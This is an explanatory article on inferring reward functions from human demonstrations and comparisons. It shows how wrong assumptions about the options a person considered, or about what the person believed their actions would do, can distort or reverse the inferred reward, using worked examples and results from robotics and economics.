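# Errors about considered options and believed dynamics when rewards are inferred from human choices

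## How is a reward inferred from a person's choice?

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they choose. An algorithm observes some behaviour, such as the route a commuter drives or the chatbot answer a reader prefers, and searches for a *reward function* that would explain it. A reward function gives every possible course of events a number, which is higher where the person likes it better. A robot or a program can then act to make that number large. Engineers infer the reward function from choices because it is hard to write down directly. Nobody has a ready formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from earlier work.

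Economists and computer scientists came to the problem separately. Economists needed to know households' preferences to predict how they would respond to, for example, a change in car taxes. Machine-learning researchers wanted machines that could learn a task by watching someone do it. Since a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000, they have called this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. In the largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of, developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps data. Chatbot developers use the same mathematics when they fit a reward function to people's judgements of a language model's answers and then train the model to score highly on it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*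 (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces this process back to the economists' models of choice.

All of these methods need a model of the person, because a choice on its own is evidence of very little. Suppose a woman takes the stairs. She may like the exercise, or she may not have noticed the lift, or she may think it is out of order. To use her choice as evidence for or against a reward function, the algorithm (from here on, the *learner*) must assume which options she was considering and what she expected each to lead to, and either assumption can be wrong.

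### Trajectories, demonstrations and comparisons

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the positions of a robot arm and what it does at each one. The symbol $\xi$ usually denotes one trajectory, and $\Xi$ denotes the set of all trajectories. The reward function $r$ assigns each trajectory a number, $r(\xi)$.

People supply evidence about $r$ mainly in two ways. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the behaviour, such as steering a robot arm, driving a route or writing the ideal reply. The learner treats this as a choice among all the behaviours the person could have performed. In a *comparison*, the learner presents two trajectories or two outputs, and the person says which is better. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks a chatbot how to answer a professor about a late assignment. For a demonstration, an expert writes a courteous apology. For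 a comparison, an annotator chooses between that apology and a curt alternative (just say you were busy).

The annotator chose between two options shown on the screen. The expert who wrote the apology could, in principle, have typed any reply, and no one had listed the possibilities.

### The reward-rational choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback into a single scheme. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) build on it directly in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. The scheme treats whatever the person does as a choice, and the modeller must specify two things.

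One is the *choice set* $C$, the options the person chooses from. For a comparison, $C = \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}$. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take $C$ to be all of $\Xi$.

The other is the *grounding function* $\psi$, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. It is needed because rewards attach to trajectories, and people often choose between other things, such as whether to press a robot's off switch. Jeon and colleagues map pressing the switch to the trajectory where the robot does what it did up to that moment and then stands still, and not pressing it to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Some options stand for many trajectories. The instruction "Do not go over the water" fits every path that avoids the water, so $\psi$ maps it to a probability distribution over those paths. For demonstrations and comparisons of whole trajectories, each option is already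 a trajectory, so $\psi$ maps it to itself.

With $C$ and $\psi$ in place, the model gives the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks the option $c^*$:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]$ is the average reward of the trajectories that option $c$ stands for. The numerator grows exponentially with the reward of the chosen option. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option in $C$, so the probabilities sum to one. A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose options with higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the person always takes an option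 with the highest reward.

In that limit, each choice gives a set of inequalities, $r(\psi(c^*)) \geq r(\psi(c))$ for every $c$ in $C$. A comparison yields one inequality. A demonstration yields one for every trajectory the person rejected, so it is very informative. When Larian and colleagues allowed a learner five queries of a single kind in a small test environment, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards. But this inference assumes that the person considered and rejected those trajectories. Jeon and colleagues describe the same trade-off. An implicit choice set lets the person search through options that no one could list, but the learner may have the wrong set because no one observes it.

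The exponential form of the Boltzmann formula can be derived in two ways. Jeon and colleagues start with a person who settles for good enough, so that their average reward falls short of the best available by some amount $\epsilon$. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumptions. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a smaller $\beta$. In the economists' derivation, the person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. So $\beta$ can represent either the person's errors or the observer's ignorance, though few people worry about this distinction in practice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026)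 describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decisions, with $\beta$ normally a single fixed number for overall noisiness. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that the absolute size of $\beta$ means nothing by itself, because doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability the same.

The last step is Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior $P(r)$ over candidate reward functions, sees the choice, and reweights each candidate by how probable it made that choice:

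$$P(r \mid c^*, C) = \frac{P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c^* \mid r', C)\, P(r')}$$

### The same purchase against different alternatives

The choice set appears only in the denominator of this calculation, where it is easy to overlook. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates its importance with a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is dull, cheaper and holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

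Freedman and colleagues give no numbers for this story, so the ones here are made up for illustration. The learner considers two hypotheses, starts with a probability of 50% for each, and uses $\beta = 2$. Under "likes flashy packaging", the flashy pack has reward 1 and the plain pack has reward 0. Under "prefers the plain pack", the flashy pack has reward 0 and the plain pack has reward 1.

If the choice set contains both packs, a shopper who likes flashy packaging buys the flashy one with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$, and a shopper who prefers the plain pack buys the flashy one with probability $1/(1 + e^2) \approx 0.12$. If the choice set contains only the flashy pack, both kinds of shopper buy it with probability 1, because the numerator and denominator are equal.

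| | Only the flashy pack in $C$ | Both packs in $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the purchase if the shopper likes flashy packaging | 1 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the purchase if the shopper prefers the plain pack | 1 | 0.12 |
| Learner's belief in "likes flashy packaging" afterwards | 50% | 88% |

Both columns use the same purchase, prior and $\beta$. In the left column, the learner correctly learns nothing, because a choice from a set of one carries no information about taste. In the right column, it ends up fairly sure of a conclusion it has no evidence for.

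More data makes this worse. If the shopper keeps coming back and overlooking the plain pack, each purchase multiplies the odds by $e^2$ for a learner with the wrong choice set. That learner goes from 88% after the first trip to 98% after the second and 99.8% after the third, while a learner with the right choice set stays at 50%. A smaller $\beta$ only slows the change. At $\beta = 1$ the first purchase takes the learner to 73%, and any value above zero moves it in the same direction. The noise parameter doesn't fix the error because it allows for random slips, and a shopper who slipped at random would sometimes buy the plain pack, which this shopper never does.

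Pitis describes the underlying property of the formula, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is in the set. Removing an option with probability $\pi$ multiplies the probabilities of the others by $1/(1-\pi)$. The plain pack had a probability of 12% under "likes flashy packaging" and 88% under the rival hypothesis. Removing it raises the flashy pack's probability to 100% under both, so the two hypotheses no longer predict different choices.

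The same property makes the result depend on how the learner counts options. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. The formula gives those ten a combined probability of about 91%, although they amount to one option. Similarly, if the learner lists ten identical plain packs on the supermarket shelf as ten options, then with the numbers above, one purchase of the flashy pack raises the learner's confidence to 97% instead of 88%, because the shopper seems to have turned down many more options. This is a problem for demonstrations because a list of all possible trajectories contains many near-copies.

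### Two errors in the model of the person

*Misspecification* is a difference between the learner's model of a person and the actual person. Among its many kinds, Freedman and colleagues mention wrong assumptions about which rewards a person might have and about whether the person is deliberately teaching. They treat a wrong choice set and a wrong model of the person's beliefs about the environment as separate problems.

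A *choice-set error* is a wrong $C$. The *considered set*, $C_H$, contains the options that the person could give and weighed. The *assumed set*, $C_R$, contains the options that the learner believes the person weighed. The person chooses from $C_H$, but the learner updates as though the choice came from $C_R$, which is a different set. The learner can detect the error if the person does something outside $C_R$, which the learner had ruled out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on some safe default behaviour. The learner can't detect the error this way in the peanut example, because the flashy pack is in both sets.

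Options can be missing from $C_H$ for several reasons. The person may lack the skill to carry them out. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) defines the choice set as the trajectories a person is capable of showing, and an inexperienced operator of a robot arm may be unable to keep a cup upright. The person may also fail to notice an option, as with the peanuts. And most options never come to mind. According to *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, a psychology paper that treats options as mental representations, people could do an almost infinite number of things at any moment but consider very few of them. The standard assumption that a demonstration is a choice from all of $\Xi$ therefore seems unrealistic. Zeng and colleagues list the same limitation for language models, where the demonstration model assumes complete information about the possible responses.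 The harm depends on how $C_H$ and $C_R$ overlap. Freedman and colleagues distinguish five classes of overlap, some of which are harmless on average and one of which can reverse the inferred reward.

A *believed-dynamics error* concerns the grounding. People do not pick trajectories off a shelf. They pick actions, and the environment turns actions into trajectories. Jeon and colleagues allow for this with a variant of their model that scores each action $a$ in a state $s$ by its *Q-value*, the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards:

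$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the *dynamics*, is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future value. Larian and colleagues model demonstrations this way, one step at a time, and the choice set is all the actions available in the current state.

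$T$ could be either the *true dynamics*, which are how actions really change the environment, or the *believed dynamics*, which are how the person thinks they do. People choose actions based on the believed dynamics, so a learner that computes Q-values from the true dynamics ties each action to an outcome the person may never have expected. For example, it could wrongly infer that a tennis player who hits the ball into the net wanted it there. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that actions can be poor in the real world but near-optimal under the dynamics the person believes in, and that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes the believed and true dynamics are identical.

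Economists make the same assumption under the name *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. Researchers make it because behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and what they believe. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a complete record of how often the person takes each action in each state contains 30 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 431 numbers in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that could explain that record. The learner therefore has to fix something in advance, and beliefs are the obvious candidate because it can often measure the true dynamics itself.

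The two errors are distinct in the formula, but they can describe the same event. Suppose a man walks down a long corridor because he wrongly thinks the door on the shorter route is locked. We can model this by leaving the short route out of his considered set $C$, or by keeping it in the set and grounding it in a different outcome, standing in front of a locked door. With the peanut numbers (the preferred route has reward 1, the other 0, and $\beta = 2$), a learner that assumes he knew the door was open becomes 88% sure that he likes the corridor. If the learner removes the short route from $C$, that probability returns to 50%. If it instead keeps the route and grounds it in the locked-door outcome, with a reward of, say, −3 under both hypotheses, the probability is a few hundredths of a percentage point above 50%.

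Errors about considered options and errors about believed dynamics overlap only partly. A man who has forgotten that the door exists has no false belief about locks, and pointing at the door is enough to put the short route back in his considered set, but pointing does not help a man who thinks the door is locked. A visitor who wrongly believes a locked door is open will walk up to it, try the handle and turn round. The visitor had considered every option, but a learner that knows the door is locked, and assumes the visitor knew it too, has to infer that the detour had some reward.

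## Which errors about the options are harmless, and which reverse the inferred reward?

A learner can be wrong about the considered set by adding options the person never weighed, leaving out options the person did weigh, or both. The choice set appears only in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so we can work out the effect of each error exactly.

### Adding or dropping one option

Suppose the person chose $c$ from the set $C$, and the learner wrongly adds an option $x$. Write $w(c) = \exp(\beta\, r(c))$ for the weight of an option under the reward function $r$, and $Z$ for the sum of the weights in $C$. Then

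$$P(c \mid r, C \cup \{x\}) = \frac{w(c)}{Z + w(x)} = \frac{w(c)}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + w(x)} = P(c \mid r, C)\,\big(1 - P(x \mid r, C \cup \{x\})\big)$$

The last factor is the probability that a person with reward function $r$ would have passed over $x$ had it been available. Adding $x$ to the options lowers the likelihood of every candidate reward function, and lowers it most for those that favour $x$. If two candidates make $x$ equally probable, the odds between them stay the same. The error is most harmful when $x$ is what the person's true reward would have picked, because the learner then treats an option the person never had as one they refused.

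The coffee example in *I Know What You Meant* shows how serious an error about the options can be. A person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. They want to keep the cup upright, but as a beginner they can't avoid spilling at least three-quarters of the coffee. *I Know What You Meant* doesn't work through the calculation, so the figures below are made up for illustration. The five possible demonstrations spill none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the coffee. The learner considers two hypotheses, "keep upright" (the reward is minus the fraction spilled) and "spill" (the reward is the fraction spilled). It initially gives each a probability of 50% and uses $\beta = 4$.

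The beginner can manage only a spill of 0.75 or 1, and chooses 0.75. A learner with the right set, {0.75, 1}, gives this choice a probability of 0.73 under "keep upright" and 0.27 under "spill", so it becomes 73% sure of "keep upright". Now suppose the learner mistakenly adds an option that the beginner cannot perform, spilling nothing. Someone who wanted the cup upright would take it with probability 0.94, and someone who wanted to spill would take it with probability 0.01. The identity multiplies the odds of "keep upright" by $0.064/0.987$, or about 0.065, so the learner's belief in it drops from 73% to 15%, which reverses the inference. Adding a spill of 0.875 instead would have left the belief at 73%, since both hypotheses give that option a probability of 31%.

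Dropping an option $x$ has the opposite effect. It divides the probability of the person's choice by $1 - P(x \mid r, C)$, so the candidate rewards that favoured $x$ gain the most. Suppose an expert can produce all five spill levels and shows 0. With the right set, the learner is 98% sure of "keep upright". If it leaves out the three messiest options, it still favours "keep upright", but with only 73% confidence. Those three options had a combined probability of 96% under "spill", so the learner is ignoring strong evidence when it ignores that the expert avoided them.

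### The same errors in economics

Economists face this problem when they estimate tastes from purchases without knowing which products each shopper saw. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, derive an equivalent result. A model that assumes a shopper saw more products than she did omits a correction term, the logarithm of the probability that she would have picked something from her real set if offered the assumed one. The lower that probability, the larger the likely error.

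They also measured the error in simulations. A thousand simulated consumers each made ten choices among at most five products. The true coefficient on their taste for a product attribute was 2, and the estimation assumed that everyone always saw all five products. The estimated coefficient was too low by 0.22 on average when 10% of consumers were missing one product at random, and by 0.72 when half were. When 30% saw only two of the five, the shortfall was 1.14, more than half the true value. The shortfall also depended on which product was missing. If 10% of consumers lacked their favourite, it was 0.35 when the favourite was slightly better than the runner-up and 0.74 when it was much better.

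All of these estimates kept the right sign. At least half of the simulated consumers had the full set in every run, and in most runs the missing products were random. The coffee beginner lacks all the good options but has all the worst ones, so no other choices correct the estimate.

Researchers in this field routinely drop options. Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 that a researcher can estimate tastes from a subset of the alternatives when the full list is unmanageably long, because removing options leaves the ratios between the remaining choice probabilities unchanged. Crawford and colleagues wrote that any subset of the true set would do. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that this is too strong. McFadden's result needs either a correction term or a condition called *uniform conditioning*, which requires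 that the researcher was equally likely to end up with that subset whichever of its members the person had chosen. A list fixed in advance meets this condition, as does the chosen option plus a few others drawn at random.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accept the point and give an example where the condition fails. A shopper buys brand 1 and then brand 2. From these purchases, the researcher assumes she considered both brands on both trips, and compares her sequence with three others: 1 then 1, 2 then 1, and 2 then 2. But if she had bought brand 1 twice, the researcher would have built a set containing only brand 1. Neither sequence with a repeated brand could have produced the two-brand set, so both must be removed from the comparison.

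Their corrected study of chocolate-bar purchases illustrates how much the assumed set matters with real data. If we assume buyers considered every bar, a one-standard-deviation increase in advertising added an estimated 52.5 pence to what a bar was worth to them. If we assume they considered only bars they had bought in the past year, the estimate falls to 25.9 pence. The average bar cost 58 pence. The true value is unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison which assumption gives the closer estimate.

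### Adding copies of an option

A learner can also get the option set wrong by listing near-copies of options the person had. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people respond to extra copies as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw two additional routes on the right, as short as the first. If the three right-hand routes count as separate options, the formula predicts that only 23% will go left, but 41% did. The paper's proposed model, which gives less weight to a trajectory when many others resemble it, predicted 47.5%. The data were compatible with this model and not with the Boltzmann prediction.

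Near-copies also distort the inferred reward, as the identical packs of peanuts did. If the learner lists ten almost identical ways to carry the cup without spilling, and one way for each of the other four levels, its belief in "keep upright" after the expert's demonstration is 90% instead of 98%. This error is mild, and it occurs even though the expert could have performed everything on the list.

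### Five classes of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues label each choice-set error with a letter and a number. The letter depends on $c^*$, the best option across both sets under the person's true reward. In class A, $c^*$ is in both the person's considered set $C_H$ and the learner's assumed set $C_R$. In class B, it is only in $C_R$. (No class has $c^*$ only in $C_H$, because the person would then choose $c^*$ and the learner would observe a choice outside $C_R$.) The number is 1 if $C_R$ is a smaller set inside $C_H$, 2 if $C_R$ contains all of $C_H$ and more, and 3 if each set has options that the other lacks. There is no B1, because a set inside $C_H$ can't contain an option that $C_H$ lacks.

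The table gives a coffee example of each class. In every row, the person wants the cup upright and spills as little as they can.

| Class | Spills the person can produce | Demonstration | Spills the learner assumes | Belief in "keep upright" with the right set | Belief with the assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | all five | 0 | 0, 0.25 | 98% | 73% |
| A2 | 0, 0.25 | 0 | all five | 73% | 98% |
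| A3 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0.75, 1 | 88% | 99% |
| B2 | 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | all five | 73% | 12% |
| B3 | 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 73% | 5% |

In the three A rows, the learner's confidence is too high or too low, but it always favours the true reward. In the B rows, it assigns probabilities of 88% and 95% to the person wanting to spill coffee.

In class A, the demonstration is the best option in the assumed set according to the true reward, so the true reward explains it well whatever else is in the set. In class B, the assumed set contains a better option, so the true reward can explain the demonstration only as a mistake, and a rival reward that makes it look deliberate becomes more plausible. If the only candidates are two opposite rewards, a class A error can't reverse the inference, but with many candidates it can still do some harm because a rival may explain the choice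 even better than the true reward does.

For evenly spaced spill levels, the calculation has a simple form. If $s$ is the spill the person showed and $m$ is the midpoint of the assumed set, then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{keep upright} \mid s)}{P(\text{spill} \mid s)} = 2\beta\,(m - s)$$

The inferred reward in effect depends on whether the person spilled less or more than the midpoint of the amounts the learner assumes were possible. The beginner's 0.75 is below the midpoint of {0.75, 1}, which is 0.875, but above the midpoint of the full range, which is 0.5. As with the peanuts, $\beta$ affects only the learner's confidence, and repeated demonstrations increase its confidence in the same answer.

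### Does B2 reverse the reward, or only B3?

Freedman and colleagues identify B3 as the worst case. The learner is misled most when the demonstration is the worst option in the assumed set, because the learner then updates directly away from the truth. This can't happen in B2 if the person had at least two options. The assumed set contains all the person's options, including those they rejected, so at least one is worse than the demonstration.

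In one of their gridworlds, a small simulated map of squares, some squares contain lava, which the person dislikes, and every step carries a small penalty. The person can choose between only two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. With a B2 set that adds shorter paths crossing the same amount of lava, the learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long walks. With a B3 set in which the chosen path is both the longest and the one with the most lava, the learner infers that the person likes both long walks and lava.

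B2 reversed half of the reward in their own example, and it reverses all of it in the coffee example. Including one worse option does little to prevent this when the set also has three better ones. The severity of B2's error depends on the person's skill. In the next table, the person can produce every spill level from their minimum up to 1, and demonstrates the minimum.

| Least the person can spill | Belief in "keep upright" with the right set | Belief if the learner assumes all five levels |
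|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |

The first row contains no error, and the other four are all B2. For someone who is slightly clumsy, the error hardly matters. At a minimum of 0.5, the learner learns nothing from a demonstration that should have taught it a lot, and beyond that it learns the opposite of the truth. The people in the bottom rows are also the ones who most need an assistive robot arm. The protection that Freedman and colleagues describe fails in the last row, because a person with only one option can end up showing the worst item on the learner's list.

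This situation still arises in robotics. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study competent demonstrators who work through a restrictive interface, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time when the arm can move along all of them at once. They argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning turns the limits of the interface into part of the reward. In one test, the demonstrator could step only up, down, left or right across a grid, while the robot could also step diagonally. The standard methods, some of which infer a reward, kept to the demonstrated route along two edges. Only Li and colleagues' own method, which rewards progress towards the goal and ignores how the demonstrator moved, found the diagonal. A B2 error would produce the same failure, but this isn't a clean test of one, because the standard methods did not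 compute a Boltzmann posterior over a list of options, and some of them give low reward to any place the demonstrator never visited.

### The gridworld experiment

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from each class of error in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. The robot starts in the top left corner and can move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. An episode ends when it reaches the goal in the bottom right corner or after 35 steps. The reward depends on the lava crossed, the number of steps and whether the robot reaches the goal. The learner is given the value of the goal but not the weights on lava and steps, and it starts with a uniform prior over those weights.

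For each gridworld, they collected every path that was best under at least one candidate reward. From this collection they drew six random pairs of sets, $C_H$ and $C_R$, for each class, which made 24 runs per class across the gridworlds. In each run, a simulated person chose the best path in $C_H$. The learner updated on this path twice, once with $C_H$ and once with $C_R$, and planned a route from each result.

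Regret here is the true reward of the route planned with the right set of options, minus that of the route planned with the wrong set. The baseline learner is given the options the person actually considered, but may still be uncertain about the reward. Regret can therefore be negative by luck, for example when the wrong set leads the learner to assign a higher probability to something that happens to be true.

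| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not given | not given |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not given | not given |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 | 24.73 |

The median regret was 0 in all five classes because the wrong set usually changed the learner's beliefs too little to change its route. The coffee robot behaves the same way if it averages the two rewards, weighted by its beliefs, and takes the highest-scoring action. It carries the cup level if its belief in "keep upright" is above 50% and pours everything out if it is below. The A1 error lowers that belief from 98% to 73%, so the robot still carries the cup level and there is no regret. The B2 and B3 errors lead to different beliefs, but both make it pour out a full cup. Regret of this kind tends to be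 zero in most cases and large in a few.

The means follow the order the coffee example suggests, with the A classes near zero, B2 worse and B3 much worse. But 24 runs are few for such skewed data. The B3 mean has a standard error of about 1.3, which puts it only about one and a half standard errors above zero, and the single worst run accounts for half of the total regret. The B2 mean is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of 0.13. The argument about worst options is therefore a better reason to worry about B3 than the average is, though the experiment shows that random sets do sometimes produce the disaster.

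Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are unrealistic, because the options people lack tend to be the difficult ones, which are often the best, as with the coffee. So they tested one plausible human bias in a fifth gridworld. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and considered only paths that finish there. This ruled out a path that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere, so the person gave a long path to the goal that crosses lava. The learner's assumed set included the lava-free path, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. This is a B2 error by their definitions, and its regret was 0.666, almost three times the B2 average. One extra path in the assumed set caused it, much as one extra option reversed the inference about the coffee.

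### When do the errors cancel out?

The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this and gives a precise sense in which some choice-set errors are harmless on average.

Let $R(C, c)$ be the true reward that the robot earns if the learner sees the choice $c$, assumes that it came from $C$, and acts on the result. If the person's set is $C_x$ and the learner assumes $C_y$, the regret is

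$$\text{Regret}(C_x, C_y) = R(C_x, c_x) - R(C_y, c_x)$$

where $c_x$ is the person's choice from $C_x$. The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the person would make the same choice from either set, so $c_x = c_y = c$. Swapping the sets then only changes the sign:

$$\text{Regret}(C_y, C_x) = R(C_y, c) - R(C_x, c) = -\,\text{Regret}(C_x, C_y)$$

The second is that the pairs of sets come from a symmetric distribution, in which a person with $C_x$ facing a learner that assumes $C_y$ is as likely as the reverse. Each regret value is then as likely as its negative, so the expected regret is zero.

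Swapping the sets in an A1 case gives an A2 case, as the first two rows of the coffee table show, where 98% and 73% are reversed. The matching experimental figures for A1 and A2 are weaker support for the theorem than they look, because the A2 runs were presumably the A1 runs with the sets swapped, which would have guaranteed the symmetry. Two independent random samples of 24 would hardly ever have the same standard deviation to four decimal places. A3 is more informative. The best option is also in both sets there, so a person who always picks the best will choose it from either. Swapping the sets gives another A3 case, and the theorem covers the class as a whole. The mean regret of −0.001 for A3 is what the theorem predicts.

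The first condition excludes class B. The coffee beginner picks 0.75 from {0.75, 1}, but someone with all five options would pick 0. If we swap the sets in the B2 example, the person picks 0 while the learner assumes that only 0.75 and 1 are possible. The learner detects the mismatch, so no undetected case with the opposite sign offsets the harm.

The same condition also requires the person to choose without noise. An expert who is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 4$ shows a spill of 0 about 64% of the time when all five levels are available, and 73% of the time when only 0 and 0.25 are. Because such a person may choose differently from the two sets, the proof no longer holds. The learner in the experiment assumed exactly that kind of noise, but the simulated person was a perfect optimiser, so even the learner with the right choice set had the wrong model of the person. In the coffee example,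 a learner that knew the beginner never slips would be certain of "keep upright" after one demonstration, because someone who wanted to spill would have shown 1. The learner in the table gives "keep upright" only 73% because it allows for slips that never happen.

The B2 reversal occurs even without this mismatch. If the beginner has the noise that the learner expects, they show a spill of 0.75 in 73% of demonstrations and a total spill of 1 in the rest. When the learner assumes the correct set of options, each demonstration adds 0.46 on average to the log-odds of "keep upright", and the learner gradually infers the correct reward. When it assumes that all five levels were available, each demonstration subtracts 2.5 on average. Under that assumption, a total spill is even stronger evidence for "spill" than a spill of 0.75, so the noise makes the error worse.

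The second condition, symmetric sampling, is harder to meet in practice. It requires learners to leave out options as often as they add them, and for the same pairs of sets. A learner that treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, as is usual, only adds options. Its errors are all A2 or B2, with no A1 errors to balance them. Which error it makes depends on whether the person had thought of the best trajectory and could perform it.

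## Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Engineers rarely know which options a person considered, so they have to choose whether to assume too many or too few, and the published advice conflicts. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards too many. This makes A2 errors more likely, but those had slightly negative regret in their experiment. It also makes B3 errors, which did the most harm, less likely. In *I Know What You Meant*, Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey give the opposite advice. They argue that an assistive robot should assume its user had few other options, because a robot that thinks the user could have done anything will mistake clumsy actions for intentional ones.

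Neither reason for assuming a large set of options is strong. The mean regret for A2 was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could easily be zero or positive. A set that includes everything the person can do only turns a B3 error into a B2 error. In the coffee example, the B3 learner omitted a total spill from its options and gave "keep upright" a probability of 5%. Adding the total spill raises that probability to 12%, but the robot still pours out the coffee.

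### If the person never slips

Jonnavittula and Losey start with a simplified case in which the person always takes the best option they have (an infinite $\beta$), no two trajectories have the same reward, and the assumed set always contains the demonstration, since the robot can add it after seeing it. The Boltzmann formula then gives a candidate reward a likelihood of 1 if it ranks the demonstration first in the assumed set and 0 if it doesn't, so the robot learns by ruling out candidates.

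To illustrate this, the coffee example needs a third candidate besides "keep upright" and "spill". The person might want to spill exactly three-quarters of the cup, with a reward that falls as the spill gets further from that amount. The learner gives each candidate a probability of one third. The beginner, who can only spill three-quarters of the cup or all of it, spills three-quarters.

| Spills the learner assumes | Candidates that survive | Entropy of the belief |
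|---|---|---|
| 0.75 only | all three | 1.58 bits |
| 0.75 and 1 (correct) | "keep upright", "spill three-quarters" | 1 bit |
| all five | "spill three-quarters" | 0 bits |

*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. It is 0 bits when the learner is certain and 1 bit when the belief is split evenly between two candidates.

Jonnavittula and Losey state in Proposition 1 that overestimating the person's options makes a learner "risk-seeking" and underestimating them makes it "risk-averse", meaning that its belief has less or more entropy, respectively, than that of a learner with the right set. If a demonstration is best in a set, it is also best in any smaller set that contains it, so adding options can only rule out more candidate rewards and removing options can only bring some back. The claim about entropy also needs a fairly even prior, because a learner that starts out 90% sure of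 one candidate and then rules it out may end up with more entropy than it began with.

Proposition 2 says that, in the worst case, overestimating leads the learner to the wrong reward with complete confidence, as in the bottom row. The enlarged set can contain something that the true reward ranks above the demonstration, and this crosses out the true reward. If only one rival ranks the demonstration first, that rival receives all the belief. No later demonstration can undo the mistake, because Bayes' rule never revives a candidate with a probability of zero. (The rival has to exist. With only "keep upright" and "spill" as candidates, neither would rank 0.75 first among the five levels, and the learner would notice that something was wrong.)

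By Proposition 3, a learner that underestimates the options will at worst learn nothing, as in the top row. This happens when the assumed set contains only the demonstration, because every candidate reward then explains it equally well and the belief stays at the prior. The reasoning behind Proposition 1 also shows that underestimating never rules out the true reward if the person makes no mistakes, though false candidates may remain. Such a person demonstrates their best option, which the true reward also ranks first in any smaller set that contains it.

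Could the robot avoid guessing and simply wait? Each demonstration reveals something the person can do, so the robot might eventually use the demonstrations themselves as its assumed set. Proposition 4 shows why this takes too long. People who are teaching a robot try to show good behaviour, so they seldom reveal the bad behaviour they are capable of. This proposition allows for slips and scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The probability that $N$ demonstrations include a particular trajectory with the lowest reward is at most

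$$1 - \left[\frac{|C_H| - 2 + e^{\beta}}{|C_H| - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^{N}$$

where $|C_H|$ is the number of options the person has. A trajectory with reward 0 has a weight of $e^0 = 1$. Its probability is highest when the other options weigh as little as possible, which happens when one of them has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The person then shows it with probability $1/(|C_H| - 1 + e^{\beta})$ each time, and the fraction in brackets is the probability that they don't.

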